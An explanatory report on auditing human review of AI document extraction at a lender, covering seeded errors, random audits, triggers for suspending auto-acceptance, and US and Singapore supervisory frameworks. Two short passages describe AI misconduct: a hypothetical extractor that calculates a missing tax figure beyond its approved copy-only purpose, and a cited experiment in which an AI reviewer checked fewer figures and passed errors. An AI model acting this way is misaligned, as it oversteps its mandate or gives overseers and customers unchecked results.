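Reviewers may learn to recognise the seeds. Screeners told Riz à Porta and colleagues that 34% of the airport's fake-threat images contained visible flaws or implausible scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, but the effect on results seems to be small. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search 600 of the images and estimated that removing the one kind of flaw that helped screeners would raise the share of missed threats only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

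The lender has an advantage here because it can change the extracted value without altering the page image. Reviewers could still notice a pattern, such as seeds always arriving on Mondays, or remember a document from last time. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose over four years, possibly because staff had become familiar with the images. By the end, the airport needed twice as many seeds to detect differences in performance between screeners. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

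The lender should base new planted errors on those its own audits have found. Litvak acknowledges not knowing how planted errors compare with those in real papers, and the same doubt applies to any invented set. If the lender planted only misread digits, it would not learn whether reviewers catch errors caused by misunderstood rules, which participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment missed far more often.

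The more serious objection is that a seed might reach production, and the lender would send money to a planted account number. Evans and colleagues faced a similar danger with their planted mammograms, so they gave the cases fictitious names and numbers and blocked them from official interpretation. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report was then told that the case was a test.

The lender could use similar safeguards:

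- It seeds a copy of a document, while the original goes through the normal process with another reviewer.
- Seeds have no live case number, and the payment and lending systems reject any record without one.
- Before each payment run, software checks that every seed is still in the test system. If one is missing, the run waits.
- If a reviewer tries to escalate a seed, the software reveals it, so nobody phones a merchant about an invented problem.

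Reviewers should know that the queue contains seeds, as the airport's screeners did, even though they can't tell which fields they are.

### Repeating some of the reviews

Seeds test only for errors the lender has thought of. To find others, someone has to redo some of the real reviews. Each month, a person who took no part in the original reviews can re-key 600 randomly chosen reviewed fields without seeing the extracted or approved values. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing cases where people agreed with the machine, because they may have agreed without checking.

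*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes sorting review outcomes into four groups: errors corrected, errors accepted, correct values changed, and unclear cases escalated. The rework lets the lender sort outcomes this way for real documents.

If 2,016 of the 48,000 reviewed fields are still wrong, the sample will contain about 25 errors, a rate of 4.2%, give or take 1.6 percentage points. That corresponds to roughly 1,250 to 2,790 errors in the whole queue, which is consistent with the estimate from seeding. If the rework instead found that 8% of the fields were wrong, the seeded errors would be too easy to catch, and the lender should use the rework estimate.

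The 4,320 auto-accepted errors and the 2,016 missed in review give a residual error rate of 1.3%, plus or minus about 0.5 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the audit of auto-accepted fields, so any extra checking time is best spent there. The measurement work, including 200 planted correct values, takes about 21 hours a month, adding about 5% to the 400 hours of review.

### What a 1% correction rate means

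Suppose reviewers check 10,000 account numbers and correct 100. The lender can't tell from this whether extraction is accurate or its reviewers are inattentive.

| | Accurate extraction, careful review | Poor extraction, careless review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 125 | 500 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 20% |
| Corrections | 100 | 100 |
| Still wrong | 25 | 400 |
| Likely catches among 50 seeded errors | 40 | 10 |

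At £3,000 an error, the difference between the two is more than £1.1 million. Fifty seeds are enough to separate them.

A high correction rate is not reassuring by itself either, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns. Reviewers may mostly be making formatting changes, such as "Ltd" to "Limited". *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording joint work by people and AI, separates corrections that refine an answer from those that replace it. If the lender does the same, it can leave formatting changes out of its error counts.

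Other queue statistics are ambiguous in the same way:

| Observation | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews get faster | Clearer documents or more practice | Reviewers have stopped reading the page | Compare seed results before and after |
| Two reviewers nearly always agree | Both read the page correctly | Both accept the extracted value, or share a misunderstanding | See whether they also agree on wrong seeds |
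| Few decisions are reversed later | The decisions were right | Nobody looked again | Rework closed cases at random, including refusals |

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues that time saved means little until someone counts the errors that got through. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked figures in short business briefs. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when the instructions gave the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. People may react differently, but a manager who tells clerks that a model "hardly ever makes mistakes" should watch the seed results closely.

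Reversals are especially weak evidence about the review of refused loans. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that customers may stay silent because they don't know how to complain or fear that complaining will count against them. An applicant whose income the software misread may not even know about the error.

### Changes after launch

In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proves that old audits and current scores can't guarantee today's error rate without some assumption about how fast that rate can change. Two months with identical scores could have very different error rates.

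Deng's answer, designed for fraud checks, is to add an allowance that grows as the audit ages. If the lender's latest audit puts the error rate at no more than 1.5%, and it allows for a rise of 0.1 points a week, the total reaches a 2% limit after five weeks. Without a newer audit by then, the fields return to human review. The lender has to choose the allowance before it sees the results, and too small an allowance weakens the guarantee. More frequent audits keep the evidence current, but Deng found that beyond some point they take more staff time than they save.

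**New templates.** When a large employer redesigned its payslip in an earlier example, the error rate in auto-accepted data rose from 1.0% to 1.7%. A random sample of 1,500 would then contain about 26 errors instead of 15. If the lender raises an alarm at 25 errors, it has little more than an even chance of noticing the increase in the first month. It would do better to have people review the first 50 documents in any new layout, since the software can already detect when it has processed few similar pages.

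**Model updates.** A vendor can change its model without the lender noticing. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC, in its November 2026 framework for bank examiners, recognises that a one-off validation may not be enough when updates, prompts or third parties can alter a system's behaviour. The OCC also asks whether vendors must warn banks before such changes, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026). The lender should require notice in its contract but shouldn't rely on getting it. Running the same 2,000 fields with known answers through the system every week would expose many unannounced changes.

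When the vendor gives notice of a new version, the lender can run the old and new versions on 10,000 recent fields. If they disagree on 2%, people need to read only 200 fields to learn which version is better. This won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, and the new version's confidence scores still need their own calibration test.

**Reviewers' mistakes in the training data.** Jin and colleagues expect banks to refresh their confidence scores with labels from routine sample checks, which include auto-accepted items. Those labels are fairly safe to use if staff re-key the values blind. Labels from ordinary approvals still contain the errors that reviewers missed, which make up 4.2% of the lender's reviewed fields. If the system learns from these labels to give similar errors high confidence scores, those errors stop reaching the review queue. The correction rate then falls, which looks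 like an improvement.

The lender should train only on values that two people have read independently or that an audit has confirmed. It should keep seeds out of the training data, since reviewers will have approved about 40 wrong ones each month. It should also set aside some audited fields that it never trains on.

### When to stop

The lender should agree on its triggers in advance, because people under pressure can usually find a reason to wait for one more month of data.

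| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| 25 or more errors in a random sample of 1,500 auto-accepted fields | Raise the threshold for the affected fields and audit them again |
| More errors just above a threshold than the cost rule allows | Raise that threshold |
| Reviewers catch 145 or fewer of 200 seeds | Rework recent high-class reviews and fix the cause |
| An unannounced model change, or an audit that is out of date | Suspend auto-acceptance for the affected fields |
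| A wrong account number or income that has already led to a payment or decision | Suspend auto-acceptance for similar documents and trace the customers affected |

If the true error rate is still 1%, the first trigger will go off by chance about one month in 100. If the rate has doubled to 2%, it will go off about 85% of the time. If reviewers are still catching 80% of seeded errors, the seed trigger has a less than 1% chance of going off. These numbers are for simple random samples, so a lender that samples some groups more heavily needs a trigger for each group.

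Raising the threshold doesn't always help. If a model update makes the software read the wrong column with a score of 0.99, almost any workable threshold will let the errors through, and the lender has to suspend auto-acceptance instead. A higher threshold also doesn't help much when reviewers are the problem, because it sends more work to people who are already missing errors.

Suspending all auto-acceptance would require about 27 people, and the lender has three clerks, so it needs to be able to suspend one field, layout or model version at a time and put any remaining cases on hold. The risk team should make the decision, and auto-acceptance should resume only after the fields pass the original threshold test again.

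### Finding the customers affected

Suppose a vendor's update makes the software report net pay as gross pay on payslips from one payroll company. An applicant who earns £3,450.00 appears to earn £2,637.60. The bank-statement match misses the error because it tests only whether salary credits are large enough to support the stated income, so a figure that is too low always passes. The lender auto-accepts these incomes for three weeks before an audit finds the fault.

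To trace the damage, the lender needs a record of each field. Lonkar suggests that it include the text as printed, its location on the page, the converted value, the rule that converted it, the model version and the confidence score. With those records, the lender can list every income that the new version read from this layout. If it hadn't stored the model version, it would have to go back to the last audit that showed no problem, which could be months earlier.

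The list might contain 1,200 payslips. Re-keying the incomes takes 10 hours and shows that 180 are wrong. The lender then checks its decisions on those 180 and finds that it refused 45 applicants. It should contact all 45, explain the mistake and reassess them on the right income without waiting for anyone to complain. Some may have lost the house they wanted to buy, and the lender will have to consider compensation.

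The other 135 include people who received a smaller loan than they could afford and should get a new offer. The lender must also correct any copies of the wrong incomes it has passed on to other firms, and delete the wrong incomes from its training data before it next updates the confidence score.

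## What supervisors may examine

The lender could also answer a supervisor's questions with the records that help it find its 45 wrongly refused applicants. Suppose the lender owns a small national bank in the United States that uses the same extraction system. That bank's supervisor is the OCC, which on 4 November 2026 gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of AI. The accompanying bulletin, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), uses the US government's new term for AI in its title, and that term covers the lender's payslip reader.

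### The OCC's six pillars

The framework document, OCC (2026), mainly covers generative AI and AI agents, so it applies to a vision-language model that reads payslips. The OCC groups the framework's 16 components under six "pillars".

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Example from the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | It copies values from the page but may not calculate missing ones |
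| Risk | What happens if the output is wrong | £4,800 goes to a stranger |
| Control | What prevents a harmful action | A clerk re-keys a new supplier's account number before payment |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | The risk team watches the audits, and a named executive is responsible |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and recovers | It can suspend auto-acceptance for one payslip layout |
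| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | Random audits and seeded errors |

The OCC's main principle is that stronger controls may be appropriate where a failure would do more harm, however simple the technology is. Its example is a basic rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. By that reasoning, the lender's payment software deserves as much attention as its vision-language model, because the software sends money to whatever account number it receives.

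Under the purpose pillar, examiners may treat activity outside a system's approved purpose as "a control failure even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable", according to *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Suppose the extraction model can't read the tax on the timber merchant's invoice, so it subtracts the net amount from the total and returns £800.00. The figure is right, but an examiner could still object, because the model was only supposed to copy what it could read.

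Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that monitoring may also cover rare events that could cause serious harm. Average accuracy isn't enough to detect such events, so the lender has another reason to report errors in account numbers separately.

### Where extraction fits in the four tiers

The OCC also gives examiners an example of how to sort AI uses into four tiers. Steptoe lists the seven factors used in the sorting: the consequences of the decision, whether anyone can reverse it, the effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how well the bank can explain the output, and where the system came from.

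None of the OCC's examples involves reading a payslip or paying an invoice using an extracted account number, so the last column is an interpretation.

| Tier | Some of the OCC's examples | Extraction uses that probably belong here |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Autonomous payment agents; real-time credit decisions | Software pays an extracted account number, or refuses a mortgage because of an extracted income, before anyone checks the value |
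| 2: High | AI-assisted underwriting; handling of money-laundering alerts | An underwriter uses an extracted income to decide an application |
| 3: Moderate | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos | An analyst checks every figure extracted from a company's accounts before adding it to a memo |
| 4: Low | Internal productivity tools; general questions from employees | Software reads titles and dates from the bank's own training manuals |

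The OCC's tiers apply to whole uses, while the lender's consequence classes apply to single fields, and the two rankings can also differ. The lender puts an address used for routine letters in its lowest class because an error costs £2. But the OCC's lowest tier, Tier 4, excludes any use that exposes customer data, so it can't include reading addresses. Both rankings make sense, because a leak of 40,000 addresses would be serious even if the software had read every one correctly.

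Human review can also move a use to a lower tier, because the profile for Tier 3 includes mandatory human review before anyone uses the output. A bank therefore has a reason to overstate how thorough its reviews are. If the analyst in the table approves every extracted figure without looking at the accounts, the use no longer fits Tier 3, even if the bank's procedures require review. Crowell & Moring warn that banks may need to provide evidence of the human oversight their risk assessments rely on.

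### Reviews that consist of "a nominal click"

The OCC uses "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" in their usual senses, but stresses that a person on the loop needs the authority and the practical ability to intervene. A clerk who re-keys an account number before the payment run is clearly in the loop.

The 432,000 fields that the lender auto-accepts each month have neither kind of oversight. Staff audit a sample of them, which is useful for measurement, but an audit may find a wrong account number weeks after the money has gone, too late for anyone to intervene. To put someone on the loop, the lender could have a member of the payments team review each day's payments before release, with the power to hold any of them.

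That person needs enough time. If the list has 300 payments and the payments team has 15 minutes, each payment gets three seconds. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* reports that high-volume approvals and monitoring with too little time to intervene may undermine oversight. The lender could have its software pick out the 30 payments with new payees or unusual amounts, which would allow 30 seconds for each.

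The OCC wants reviewers to have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or change what the system does. It cautions banks against reducing the reviewers' role to "a nominal click". An examiner can test capacity from staff records. The lender allows its clerks 30 seconds a field. If the records showed only 100 hours for the month's 48,000 fields, clerks would have spent an average of 7.5 seconds on each, which isn't long enough to re-key an account number.

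Morrison Foerster lists volume among the factors that may determine how much human involvement a use needs, and a system that processes more documents can repeat a mistake more often. But a bank that responds to every concern by sending more fields to the same clerks could weaken its oversight. The bank can give supervisors a better answer if it can show that an independent match with a confirmed supplier account has replaced some of the reviews, and that the match works.

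### What an examiner can do about a weakness

The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners can still raise concerns, but a departure from the framework doesn't by itself justify a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a formal finding that a bank must address.

Crowell & Moring explain that since 2 November 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) have been able to issue an MRA only if a bank has violated a banking-related law or followed an imprudent practice that meets the agencies' criteria for material financial risk. A possible future violation isn't enough, but a financial risk can justify an MRA before the bank loses any money.

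Here is how those standards might apply to three problems at the lender's American bank:

- **Clerks approve routine addresses in two seconds.** An audit finds few errors, and each costs £2. An examiner could criticise the reviews but would probably have no grounds for an MRA.
- **The software misreads incomes, and the bank refuses the applicants.** US lenders have to give refused applicants the reasons in an "adverse action notice". According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC's explainability factor includes whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for these notices. The bank could trace each refusal to a low income, but the income would be wrong. Lawyers would have to decide whether that broke the law.
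- **Careless reviews leave 400 of 10,000 account numbers wrong.** At £3,000 an error, the expected loss is £1.2 million. For a small bank, that could well be a material financial risk, even if nobody has yet made the payments.

The first example would probably have worried examiners more a year earlier. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes the new standards as an attempt to focus on material financial risks instead of process and documentation. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) adds that the standards limit supervisory "lookbacks."

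Examiners will also have less time on site, because Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, is limiting the days they can spend at banks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). An examiner in a hurry might pick 25 auto-accepted fields and compare them with the documents. If 1% of all auto-accepted fields are wrong, there is a 78% chance that all 25 will be correct. The lender's own audit of 1,500 fields is far more informative, so the examiner's time would be better spent testing the audit. The examiner could re-key 25 fields that the auditors marked as wrong and 25 they marked as correct, to see whether their judgements were reliable.

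The bank still needs evidence under the narrower standards, because it has to comply with lending and payments law and can't trace a wrong decision without records. Supervisors are also still interested in banks' AI controls. Crowell & Moring cite a Reuters report from October that all three federal banking agencies were asking banks about them.

### Is a document reader a "model"?

US banks also have guidance on model risk, the risk of financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. The main text was SR 11-7, a 2011 letter from the Federal Reserve, until the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced it on 17 April 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2).

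The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the new guidance because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". They said banks should choose controls for such tools through their existing risk management. A vision-language model that reads payslips is therefore outside the guidance, though the OCC's November framework partly covers such tools for national banks.

It is harder to say whether the guidance covers an older extractor, such as a neural network that reads cheques. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". They exclude simple arithmetic, and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories.

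A bank could reasonably argue that software which only copies text isn't a model, even though the cheque reader is complex and its developers used statistical methods to train it. An account number is a label made of digits, not an estimate of a quantity. When the software reads an income of £3,450.00 from a payslip, it copies the figure without estimating what the applicant really earns. However, the agencies also say that their principles apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic.

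The confidence score makes that argument much weaker. A score of 0.97 is an estimate of the probability that a value is correct, and the bank uses it to decide which values people check. An older extractor that produces such a score therefore probably meets the definition, whatever kind of field it reads.

Applying the definition to the lender's system produces an odd result:

| Part of the system | Does the April 2026 guidance cover it? |
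|---|---|
| Check-digit and sum tests | No, because they are fixed rules and arithmetic |
| Reader that copies text from set positions on a form | No, if it only follows fixed rules |
| Older neural network that reads characters and scores them | Probably |
| Vision-language model | No, because it is generative AI |
| Classifier that calculates the vision-language model's confidence scores | Probably, because it uses statistics to estimate a probability |

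So the guidance probably covers the classifier's score but not the vision-language model's reading of the document. The lender should still validate the two together, because a classifier trained on one model's mistakes may not detect another's. The word "generative" can also describe older systems. Donut, a document reader from 2022, generates its answer as text, so a bank could argue that the guidance doesn't cover it either.

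The answer matters little for the lender's American bank. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They could still act if poor management of model risk led to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

Two ideas in the guidance are useful for any extractor. One is "effective challenge", in which a model is critically examined by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made. The colleague who signed U.S. Bank's validation reports without examining the software did not provide effective challenge. The other is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. For an extractor, that means comparing the extracted values with the page, as the lender does when staff re-key a random sample.

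The exclusion of generative AI may not last. The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin accompanying the April guidance, that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

### Other supervisors

If the lender's American bank had a state charter, the OCC would not supervise it. State supervisors have their own AI framework, which the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published in September 2026. Steptoe describes it as a risk-based approach for state examiners assessing AI at financial institutions.

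The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published guidelines on 7 October 2026 that cover all forms of AI at all financial institutions, including banks, insurers and payment firms, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. An old cheque reader would not need to count as a model to fall under them.

MAS is introducing its expectations in two stages. From 7 October 2027, institutions should have clear responsibilities for the board and senior managers, a list of their AI uses and a way to assess the risks. By 7 October 2028, they should also meet the expectations for controls, including human oversight, testing and monitoring. Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* reports that the second stage also includes having enough capable staff.

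Simple AI policies are enough where poor performance is unlikely to do significant harm, such as when staff use AI to proofread emails. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* explains that credit decisions need stricter scrutiny. A lender that extracts income data to assess loans should therefore expect supervisors to ask about more than its general AI policy.

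MAS's November 2025 consultation draft went into more detail about human oversight. According to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*, oversight should account for automation bias and decision fatigue, and interventions should be documented. Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed Rules Show MAS Is Ready to End Unchecked AI Growth* adds that effective oversight needs real authority and technical understanding.

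The lender could look for decision fatigue by comparing how many seeded errors clerks catch in the first and second halves of their shifts. With 200 seeded errors a month, each half would have about 100, and each catch rate would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. After six months, the margin would be about three points, so a fall from 80% to 70% would be obvious. The lender could then shorten the shifts or have clerks review account numbers at the start of the day.

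Ruta Merkeviciute of the European Banking Authority, who wants checks at many points in a process, might ask where the lender's checks happen. The lender could point to three, each using different evidence. A clerk reads the payslip, an underwriter compares it with a bank statement, and whoever releases a payment looks at the payee's usual amounts.

### Why a signature proves little

A clerk can click "approve" after reading an invoice carefully or without opening it. Suppose an examiner thinks a clerk is equally likely to be careful, catching 80% of errors, or careless, catching 20%. Seeing 10,000 approvals gives the examiner no reason to favour either explanation, because both kinds of clerk would have left the same record.

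Even a few seeded errors give the examiner evidence about a clerk that no number of ticks can. Each one the clerk catches multiplies the odds that the clerk is careful by four (0.8 ÷ 0.2), and each one missed divides them by four. If the clerk catches four out of five, the odds are 64 to 1. Real clerks don't fall into two groups, so the lender would need many more than five seeds to judge anyone fairly.

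A more formal signature doesn't ensure that the signer has checked the document. Swearing an affidavit is a far more serious commitment than clicking a button, but people still "robo-signed" affidavits without checking them in the American foreclosure scandal.

Reviewers can also sign honestly and still miss a mistake, as the three approvers at Citibank did. A signature is weak evidence that a review took place and no evidence that it could have caught the mistake, so an examiner has to check both.

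In a footnote to its framework, for example, the OCC says that it used AI to help prepare the document and that the content was "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human". Readers learn from this that the OCC accepts responsibility for the text, but not how closely anyone read it. Signatures are still useful because they identify who was responsible and whom to ask when something goes wrong.

Some tasks leave better evidence without extra work. A British IBAN has 22 characters, so a clerk who can't see or copy the extracted number has to read it from the page to type it correctly. An entry that matches the extracted number is strong evidence that the clerk read an account number. It doesn't prove that the clerk chose the right one if the invoice shows two, so the clerk also has to state whose account it is on the lender's review screen.

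### An evidence file for the lender

The lender can prepare for an examination by listing its claims about its reviews and attaching the records that support each one. It should also note what those records do not prove. The questions in the last column are only examples of what an examiner might ask.

| Claim | Supporting record | What it fails to prove | Possible question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A person or an independent match checks every account number before payment" | For each payment, the match result or the clerk's entry, with the time | That the stored supplier account was right | "Can you show me this for last month's ten largest payments?" |
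| "Reviewers see the whole document" | The page image and the version of the review screen | That they looked beyond the highlighted part | "Can you show me this invoice as the clerk saw it?" |
| "Reviewers can stop a payment" | Every hold, its reason, and who released it | That clerks feel free to use the power | "How often do managers overturn a hold?" |
| "Reviewers have enough time" | Hours worked and fields reviewed each day | That they spent the time reading | "How long did each field get on your busiest day?" |
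| "Reviewers know what the fields mean" | Training records and seed results by type of error | That they would recognise a new kind of error | "Which errors do they miss most, and what have you changed?" |
| "Reviewers catch 80% of errors" | Results from 200 seeds and 600 repeated reviews | That the rate holds for unusual documents | "Do the two estimates agree?" |
| "About 1% of auto-accepted fields are wrong" | A monthly audit of 1,500 random fields | That every document type is equally reliable | "How many of the errors were in account numbers or incomes?" |
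| "Risk determines our thresholds" | Each change, its reason, its approver and the length of the queue that day | That the loss estimates are realistic | "Do thresholds fall when the queue grows?" |
| "We would notice a change in the model" | Weekly tests on 2,000 known fields, and the vendor's notices | That the test fields resemble new documents | "When did the vendor last change it, and when did you find out?" |
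| "We put mistakes right" | A list of affected customers and what happened to each | That the list is complete | "Who checked that you hadn't missed anyone?" |

The last question reflects an OCC suggestion. According to Legal 500, after an AI failure a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person, and have someone independently verify that the work is complete.

The same record of held payments can support opposite conclusions. Suppose clerks held 60 payments in six months, and managers released 51 of them within an hour. If the managers had phoned the merchants and confirmed the account numbers, the process was working well, but if they only wanted to meet a 4 pm deadline, the clerks had little real authority to stop payments. The log therefore needs to record what new evidence the manager had for each release.

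No holds at all would be just as ambiguous, because there may have been nothing to stop, or the clerks may have learned that managers don't like delays. The lender could find out by adding an obvious discrepancy to a copy of an invoice, such as a supplier's name that doesn't match the account holder's, and seeing whether the clerk holds it. An examiner could ask a clerk to describe the last payment they stopped and what happened next, which might also show whether the clerk knows how to place a hold.

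An examiner may also want to follow a single payment from start to finish. National Law Review advises banks to preserve enough evidence to reconstruct important outputs and actions, including the inputs, approvals, overrides and system changes. For the timber merchant's invoice, the lender should be able to produce:

1. The original PDF and the number that the software extracted, with its score and the model version.
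2. The number that the clerk typed, their answer about whose account it was, and the time of each entry.
3. The result of the comparison, and the second clerk's entry if the first two numbers differed.
4. A note of the phone call to the merchant, including where the lender got the phone number.
5. The name of the person who released the payment, which should not be the clerk's.

If the lender can do this within minutes for a payment the examiner chooses, it has shown that the process exists and leaves records. One correct payment could be luck, so the lender would still need the audit and seed results to show that the process usually works.

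The file should include failures. Like U.S. Bank, the lender might be tempted to drop a test that produces embarrassing results. Its lawyers may also reasonably worry that a written record of a weakness could be used against it, since FinCEN relied on U.S. Bank's own records when it penalised the bank. But the most damaging of those records showed that people had known about the problem for years and done little about it. A failed audit followed by a repair is much easier to defend, and it is more believable than five years of perfect results.

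### What the law requires and what is only sensible

The law requires very little of the evidence file. The lender should know the basis for each practice, so that it doesn't drop something compulsory to save money or tell its staff that an optional test is compulsory.

| Practice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Keep copies of documents used to check customers for five years after the relationship ends | EU law, from July 2027 |
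| Involve a person in decisions to accept or reject customers | EU law, from July 2027 |
| Assign competent people to oversee a high-risk credit system | EU law, from December 2027 |
| Tell refused credit applicants the reasons | US law |
| Keep a list of AI uses and who is accountable for them | MAS guidelines, from October 2027; the OCC suggests something similar |
| Give reviewers the information, time and authority they need | OCC framework |
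| Record when reviewers intervene | The MAS draft, and law-firm advice on the OCC framework |
| Plant seeded errors, re-key values blind and audit auto-accepted fields | Inference from research on how people check data |
| Keep the evidence in one file, arranged by claim | Inference from the questions supervisors are likely to ask |

The inferences may be as important as the legal requirements. A lender could comply with every legal requirement in the table without knowing whether its reviewers catch 80% of errors or 20%. But it can change the inferred practices when it finds better ones. For example, if its clerks start to recognise the seeds, it can rely more on repeated reviews without asking permission.

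The OCC and MAS both hold an institution accountable for AI supplied by a vendor. According to National Law Review, the vendor may depend on a model from a third company, with which the institution has no contract. The institution's file should therefore name both the product and the underlying model, because a change to either could affect error rates.

### What the evidence costs

Storing the records is cheap. If an average document takes up 2 megabytes, the lender adds 80 gigabytes of images a month, or 4.8 terabytes over five years. That fits on one large hard drive, although the lender would need secure copies.

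Protecting the stored documents is a bigger problem. After five years, the lender would have 2.4 million documents full of incomes, account numbers and passport details that would be valuable to a thief. EU data protection law also forbids firms to keep personal data longer than they need it. The lender should set a deletion date for each type of document and limit access to the images. Once it no longer needs a document, the lender can delete the image and keep anonymous audit results, such as the number of errors found in each type of field.

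Writing explanations takes clerks more time than it seems to. If the lender required a reason with every review, and each took ten seconds to type, 48,000 reasons would take 133 hours a month. With the same three clerks and a fixed 400 hours, the time left to read each field would fall from 30 seconds to 20, so the checks would get worse even though the paperwork improved. If the lender required reasons only when a clerk held a document or passed it to someone else, and that happened with 5% of fields, the typing would take less than seven hours a month.

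Monitoring staff has drawbacks too. The lender needs to know who entered each value and when, so that it can trace errors and investigate fraud. It doesn't need to record clerks' screens or track their eye movements, which could show that a clerk had the right page open but not that they understood it.

Close monitoring could also lead clerks to guess. The review screen depends on them choosing "can't tell" when they are unsure, but some will avoid that answer if they think a manager is counting how often they give it. The lender can reduce this risk by telling staff what it records and why, showing the processing manager only team results, and allowing access to individual records only for a specific investigation.

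The OCC framework could create unnecessary work. A cautious compliance department might turn its 16 components into a form and require one for every combination of field and document type, though the OCC doesn't expect banks to do this. With 12 fields and five document types, that would be 60 forms. If each took an hour a month, staff could re-key 7,200 fields in the same time, almost five times the size of the lender's random audit.

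Most of the evidence file can come from logs the software already keeps. Each month, someone in the risk team could add a page about what went wrong, what the lender changed and whether the change worked. The tests behind the file take about 21 hours a month. If writing about them takes longer than that, the lender should shorten the write-up before reducing the tests.
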